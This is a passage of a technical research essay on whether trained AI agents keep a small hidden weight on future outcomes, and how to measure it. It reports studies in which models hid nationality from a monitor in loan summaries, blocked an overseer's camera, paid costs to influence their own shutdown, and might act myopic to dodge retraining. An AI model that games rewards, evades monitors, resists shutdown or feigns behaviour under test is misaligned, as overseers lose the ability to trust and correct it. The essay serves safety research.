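A spam filter puts no weight on next year because nothing in it represents next year, so it has no parameter that noise could move away from zero. An agent can only have the second term in the score P(a) + εF(a) if it computes the future value F(a), or at least something correlated with it. If an agent computes neither, noise still disturbs its scores and may decide ties, but it pushes choices towards the better future about as often as towards the worse one. The effect therefore does not build up over many decisions as the effect of a residual weight does.

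Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a version of this point for the training process. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and ignores what the agent earns afterwards. The researchers draw the training setup as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they all stop at the present step.

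This criterion is all or nothing. If later rewards counted at one billionth of their value, every path would return, and under the theorem the agent would have the same incentives as an ordinary one. The theorem shows that designers can leave the future out of the training objective exactly, but not that the trained network leaves it out. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies, but that a model that acquired some far-sightedness from another source might still act on it.

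The structural reply is also harder to apply to language models, because they do represent time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. A simple classifier applied to the activity of one layer could separate short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity of a slightly earlier layer multiplied the odds that the model would favour a long-term completion by about 3.4.

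In a model like this, noise would only have to connect an existing concept of the future to the model's choices. It is unclear how easily that happens. The researchers' push was strong, and a slightly stronger one made the output worse. Pushing at the layer where the classifier worked best also had only a weak effect, so a network can hold information about the future where it has little influence on the network's behavior. A capable myopic agent would need to hold all its information about the future in such places.

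### What training can rule out

Suppose training does act on a weight, but only in response to the agent's behavior. Training then includes some situations where the agent can give up present payoff for future value. Let R now be the largest future gain available in training per unit of present loss.

An agent with weight ε accepts a present loss of 1 for a future gain of R only if εR is greater than 1. Suppose R is the largest future gain per unit of present loss offered in training. If ε is below 1/R, the agent refuses every such offer, as an agent with zero weight would, so training cannot favour one over the other. The bound 1/R is the single-decision threshold Δ/B applied to the offer with the largest gain.

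For example, let R be 1,000 and ε be 0.0001:

| Future gain offered per unit of present loss | Value of that gain to the agent now | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | Refuses |
| 1,000 (the most in training) | 0.1 | Refuses |
| 10,000 | 1 | Is indifferent |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Accepts |

The agent passes every test in training by a wide margin. But if it later gets an offer of a million units of future reward for each unit it gives up now, it accepts, because ten thousand would have been enough.

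Developers can lower the limit by making R larger, and they can do this by shrinking the present loss rather than offering an enormous later gain. Offering 1,000 units later for 0.001 now gives a ratio of a million. But the agent has to detect the small loss and expect the later gain, and the training process has to detect which option the agent took.

That last condition becomes harder to meet as ε shrinks. In the dial example, with 100 units of future value for each unit of movement, an agent with ε = 0.0001 loses 0.00005 of present payoff per episode. If rewards vary randomly from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 1, it takes an average over about 400 million episodes to reduce the random error to the size of that loss. Because the loss shrinks with the square of ε, a weight ten times smaller requires 10,000 times as many episodes. Even where a small weight reduces reward,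 the reduction therefore soon becomes too small to detect by comparing scores.

At an exact tie the ratio is infinite, so ties are the most sensitive test. But an agent that uses the future to break a tie loses no reward, so ordinary training won't correct it. To remove this behaviour, developers would have to penalise the choice itself.

### Far-sighted learners with a discount factor of zero

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues had their learners play a dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and adds one point at the next step. Because the future gain is only twice the present loss, a residual weight could explain cooperation only if it were above 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.01 would defect every time and pass the test. The failures in this experiment must therefore have come from something other than a small leftover weight.

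A basic learning algorithm with γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed this. Learners in large populations with frequent replacement often cooperated, although each one still learned with γ = 0. One reason is that population-based training selects on consequences that each learner's own algorithm ignores. A learner that keeps defecting earns −1/2 per step because its previous defection lowers its current reward, while one that keeps cooperating earns 0, so selection keeps the cooperator. With a different outer process, which maximised total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one.

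They also found a partial remedy, which is to move each learner to a different copy of the game at every step. The benefit of its cooperation then goes to another learner, so selection no longer favors cooperation. This brought cooperation down to near the original level, though it still reached about 20% in small populations with replacement at every step. The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer process still led recommenders to change their users' interests faster and further.

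The failures without any outer process were more fragile. Of 30 Q-learning runs, 10 ended in mostly cooperative behaviour, which persisted in much longer runs. But each learner had to start in a cooperative state, with one invented memory of defecting after a defection. Without such a start, the learners always ended up defecting.

The experiment is good evidence that setting γ to zero in the algorithm does not guarantee myopic behaviour. It also suggests a risk when developers train many models and keep the best one, because this selection acts as a weak outer process. It could favour models that care about later episodes if a model's earlier behaviour affects the score developers use to choose it. However, such selection would push systematically towards patience. The experiment did not test random noise around zero, which is a different mechanism.

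### Between one step and the whole episode

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks for language models and one small grid world. In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote trivial tests that bad programs could pass. Models trained with MONA got lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

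In the second task, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA models scored about 0.4, while ordinarily trained models scored higher because they had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary.

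These two tasks have only two steps each, so they compare zero weight on the second step with full weight. The grid world allows horizons in between. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns one point and ends the episode. It can instead block a camera with a box and then push in two boxes for two points. As the researchers lengthened the horizon from one step towards the full 50, the agent blocked the camera in episodes begun from more of the starting positions. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons remained safe.

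Planning further ahead does not always lead to better long-term results. In a small example from the paper, an agent that plans one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points in total, while one that plans two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

None of these horizons corresponds to a small residual weight. Extending the horizon from one step to two gives the second step full weight and the third none, whereas a discount factor of 0.01 would give every later step a very small weight. The numbers in the grid world allow a rough estimate of how much weight would be safe. Each wasted step lowers a perfect overseer's approval by at least 0.01, and the second box is worth 1. An agent that put a weight below 0.01 on later points from the environment would therefore not waste even one step reaching the camera.

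Without the overseer's approval, most moves in the grid world earn the same immediate reward, so nearly every decision is a tie. The approval replaces those ties with small gaps that favour the intended route. Training can also use these gaps to correct bad behaviour. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. But noise in the overseer's estimates can easily exceed 0.01, and then the gaps no longer reliably favour the intended route.

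The approval also has to come from the overseer's own foresight. One experiment on the loan task instead based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the job. The hidden signals about nationality came back, even though the agent still ignored later rewards at each step, because the approval made the present reward depend on the later result.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for the grid world from the original release's stored results. An ordinary agent trained with PPO blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then ran short pilots in which a trained classifier supplied the approval, with horizons of one and four steps. Hacking did not reappear in any strong form, but the best agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. The pilots used at most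 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so these runs provide almost no evidence about whether a four-step horizon is safe.

### Training an agent to choose at random

The closest example of training at a tie is the POST agents, which are designed to be neutral about how long they live. Researchers train them with a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. If the agent has just chosen several long lives, it gets more reward for choosing a short one. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the neutrality score is highest when the agent chooses every available length with equal probability. A separate usefulness score measures how well the agent pursues its goal at each length.

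In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley reports that simple agents trained this way in grid worlds learned both properties. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents with neural networks and to language models. On problems the agents had not seen in training, those with the new reward were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. A language model scored the maximum for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality.

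A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test, unlike the training, in which language models can pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurs:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

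The second row looks like near-complete success, but the first is less reassuring for a system that makes many decisions. If a model had ten independent chances to influence shutdown and took each with probability 0.30, it would take at least one of them 97% of the time. Training clearly changed the models' behavior a lot, but they still fairly often accepted a loss to influence shutdown, even though they gained nothing in return.

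To apply this method to myopia, a developer could offer an agent two actions with equal present reward but different effects on the next episode, then reduce the reward whenever the agent keeps choosing the action with the better future. This would train directly against a residual weight when present rewards are equal, the one case where ordinary training does not. So far, experiments have applied the method only to choices between episode lengths, which developers can easily observe.

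### Measuring concern for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in July 2026, tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses that first style than the second copy does. If the first copy uses it 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour.

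The researchers checked the method on models whose training gave some idea of their motives. The gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Højmark and colleagues also trained their own versions to flatter a user, a grader or the company's leadership, and the largest gap was for whichever one the model had been trained to flatter. The OpenAI model that sided with its grader more as training went on was o3, in a run without safety training. Later in that run, the model's honesty also depended more on whether it believed graders reward honesty.

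As it stands, this method could not detect a small weight on the future. It does not distinguish systems that want the grader's approval for its own sake from those that want it for a further purpose, so an exactly myopic reward-seeker and a patient schemer could both have a gap of 100 points. A system with 99% of its weight on reward and 1% on a long-term goal would also side with the grader in both copies, because the test sets the grader against the developers and includes no option that would advance the long-term goal.

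Researchers could, however, adapt the contrast to test for sensitivity to the future. They could use a grader that scores two styles of code equally, and instil opposite beliefs about which style gives the model more influence over later versions. If the model's choices then followed the belief, something beyond the present reward would be affecting its behaviour.

### What models say about waiting

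Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, and researchers have asked language models the same questions. The usual formula for people divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found values of k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a reward one year away keeps at least 35% of its value for the models and about 17% for people.

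These models answer as if they were far from myopic, but the questions are about hypothetical money. A model that learned from human text can give patient answers without caring about anything that happens after the conversation. An exactly myopic system that wanted a good grade today would also give patient answers if it expected the grader to like them.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that encouraged attention to either the future or the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged attention to the future. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more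 patient. A weight that changes this much with the wording may belong to the role that the prompt sets up and be weak evidence about the system across roles.

In a further test, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could pay out in time, but the model chose the larger sum in about half of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 had almost no effect. Of the 30 models tested, only some of the most capable chose sensibly in at least 95% of cases.

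The sum's lack of effect matters because the stakes claim assumes that an agent multiplies its weight on the future by the size of the prize. A model that responds to the order of the options but ignores their size does not do this, at least on such questions, and no value of ε describes its choices. More capable models may well behave differently.

Even if a model answers consistently, these questions are too coarse to distinguish between weights near zero. The largest sum in the investment test is 25 times the smaller one. By the 1/R limit, a model would always choose the earlier sum if its weight on the ten-year payment were below 4% of its weight on the six-month payment, whether the figure was 3%, one in a billion or zero.

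### An experiment that would measure the weight

A direct test needs actions that really affect later episodes, present rewards that the experimenters control precisely, and a very wide range of ratios between the later gain and the present loss. The game from Krueger and colleagues is a good starting point. In it, cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises a later reward by 1. A present loss of 0.001 would make the ratio 1,000, and a loss of 0.000001 would make it a million. With no loss, the two actions give the same present reward. Krueger and colleagues also ran this version, as a baseline for distinguishing a systematic tendency from randomness.

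If the agent always takes the action with the higher score, the experimenters reduce the immediate reward it loses by cooperating until it switches to cooperation. If it switches when that loss falls to 0.0001 of the future benefit, its weight on the future is about 0.0001. If it never switches, even when the future benefit is a million times the loss, its weight is below one in a million.

Real models choose less sharply, so the experimenters would need to separate the weight from the randomness. Suppose the odds of cooperating are

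exp((εg − l)/β),

where g is the later gain, l is the present loss and β measures how random the choice is. Varying l alone reveals β, and varying g alone reveals ε/β. If an extra loss of 0.1 lowers the logarithm of the odds by 1, then β is 0.1. If an extra gain of 1,000 raises it by 1, then ε/β is 0.001 and ε is 0.0001.

This test needs far fewer trials when the later gain is large. With these values, and with the options tied in the present, a later gain of 10 makes the agent cooperate 50.25% of the time. It would take about 160,000 trials for the extra 0.25 percentage points to reach twice their random error. With a later gain of 1,000, the agent cooperates 73% of the time, and about 20 trials are enough.

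Several controls would matter. Swapping the order of the options would remove the bias that distorted the investment test. Moving the agent between copies of the game would show whether it cooperates because its past and present actions tend to match. Another version could attach the same large numbers to something that has already happened, to check whether the model chooses options just because they contain large numbers. Experimenters would also have to ensure that no user or grader prefers the better future, since serving that preference would count as present payoff. Finally, they could train agents with known discount factors of 0, 0.0001 and 0.01 and check that the method recovers them, much as Højmark and colleagues checked their own method.

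The hardest problem is an agent that recognises the test. If it expects far more valuable opportunities later, and expects developers to retrain any agent that shows concern for the future, it has a reason to act myopically now. At a tie, doing so does not reduce its present payoff. Training the beliefs into the model, instead of stating them in a prompt that could reveal the test, would make recognition less likely. Developers would also need to repeat the measurement after further training and during use, because a weight below one in a million at the first test can change later.
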